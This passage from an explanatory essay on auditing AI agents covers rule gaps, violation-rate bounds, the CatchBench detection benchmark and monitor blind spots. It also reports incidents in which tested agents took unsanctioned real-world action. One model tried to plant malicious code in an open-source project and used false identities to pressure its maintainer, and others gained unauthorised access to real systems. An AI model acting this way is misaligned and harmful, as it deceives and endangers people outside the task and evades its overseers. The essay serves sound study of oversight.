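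The rules also have gaps. In one run, the agent twice read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them another gigabyte for $2. It had checked the usage, looked up the price and stayed below the permitted amount, so it broke no rules. The rule "check usage before refuelling" was presumably meant to make the agent act on the result, but it requires only the check. The agent followed this rule in all 181 runs where it applied.

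That leaves 49 runs that no method flagged, and Huang states that this is "not a compliance claim". Each method finds only the failures it targets. The early-warning model, for example, learned from the benchmark's scores. It caught 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark failed, but none of the 30 in which the agent restored a line whose contract had ended.

Huang sorts each requirement into one of three groups. It can be established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The agent had occasion to follow all 20 rules (the 19 in the table and one about message format) and never broke seven of them. Huang counts those seven as established, but only for these 456 runs. The requirements that no method addressed include:

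- a limit on the probability that the agent breaks the policy in ordinary use;
- the rule about ended contracts, applied to the true state of the contract instead of the recorded one;
- any rule that nobody has written down.

A perfect score on a rule doesn't put its violation rate at zero. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message. The 456 runs consist of four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at one task resemble each other, so Huang treats the tasks as the independent units. With 95% confidence, the true violation rate is then at most

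$$1 - 0.05^{1/114} \approx 2.6\%$$

Treating all the runs as independent would lower the limit to about 0.7%, which Huang considers too optimistic. Even the 2.6% limit depends on future tasks resembling those in the benchmark.

Blocking forbidden calls gives a stronger result than counting them, but the result applies to a system with the block in place, not to the one that was recorded. Huang replayed recorded calls through a check that refuses to restore a line once the agent has read that the line's contract has ended. The check rejected all 30 forbidden calls. If every such call has to pass the check, the violation can't happen. But nobody ran the agent with the check in place, so there is no evidence about what it would do after a refusal. It might do what the purchasing agent did in case F.

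Someone can mislead an agent by giving it only true facts, carefully selected. For example, a supplier could send the purchasing agent its three good references and omit the lawsuits. Every fact in the trace would then be correct, the agent's actions would follow from them, and all the checks could pass. To detect this, the auditor would have to check where the evidence came from and what was missing, and none of Huang's methods does that.

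### Failures visible before, during and after a run

A checker that finds nothing may have had too little evidence, or it may have used the evidence badly. *CatchBench* examines what auditing methods can find at three stages. Before a run, they have only the agent's configuration. During it, they have part of the trace, and afterwards they have all of it. The benchmark contains 1,187 configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. The table gives the best score for each question and the score of a trivial method, which flags everything in the first row and guesses at random in the others:

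| Stage | Question | Measure | Trivial method | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Which tools does the agent not need? | F1 | 0.601 | 0.695 |
| During | Will this coding run fail? | AUC | 0.483 | 0.818 |
| During | Will this customer-service run fail? | AUC | 0.498 | 0.645 |
| After | Did this coding run fail? | AUC | 0.483 | 0.850 |
| After | Did this customer-service run fail? | AUC | 0.498 | 0.665 |
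| After | Which step caused the failure? | Share correct | 0.119 | 0.452 |

F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unnecessary tools that are flagged. AUC is the probability that a method gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores during a run are averages over four points, from a quarter of the way through to the end.

In the customer-service results, which matter most for this inference, the best method ranks a failed run above a successful one only about two-thirds of the time, even with the whole trace. When it raises no alarm, that is weak evidence that the customer got what they needed. Zhao, Li and colleagues stress that one can't tell from a low score alone whether the record or the method is at fault, so a longer log may not help.

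The coding results look better, partly because failed coding runs tend to be shorter. After a quarter of each run, a formula that used only the run's size scored 0.794. A live monitor couldn't rely on this, because the quarter mark depends on the run's final length, which isn't known while the agent is still working. The 0.850 is also unreliable, since it came from a method whose score changes a lot with its random starting values. The best stable method scored about 0.82.

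Finding the step that caused a failure remains difficult even for newer models. GPT-5.5 scored highest in the main comparison, identifying that step in 45.2% of 126 failed runs. In repeated tests outside that comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The models had the information that every run had failed, whereas an auditor with a clean trace doesn't know whether there is an error to find.

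### What the agent did and why it did it

An incident in July 2026 showed that a good record can leave much unexplained. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, records 19 such instances in 122 attempts. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

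Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards and that AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI said it had not told the models to avoid the internet. An auditor who compared the trace with those instructions would therefore have found that the internet use broke no instruction, although nobody had authorised the attacks.

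The records showed what the model did, but AISI was at first unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". If the model had mistaken a real person for part of a fictional exercise, clearer instructions might have prevented the action.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a separate AISI study from October 2026, examines why the model pursued the attack. The tool calls alone couldn't have shown this, because a model that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise might have sent the same messages as one that knew the maintainer was real. As with supplier A's bid, a tester would have to change one fact, such as what the model is told about the maintainer, and compare the runs to distinguish these cases. Even then, the new runs wouldn't establish what the model believed in the original run.

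The attack would also be hard to catch with a rule about which tools the agent may call, because opening an account and writing to a maintainer are ordinary actions, and the deception was in the false identities.

Anthropic had also reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The same commands would have been harmless in a simulation, so an auditor couldn't tell from the commands alone whether they were harmful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate, and Anthropic promised it access to transcripts from outside the incident period as well. The wider access is sensible because investigators can't tell from the transcripts of known incidents how often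 similar behaviour went unnoticed.
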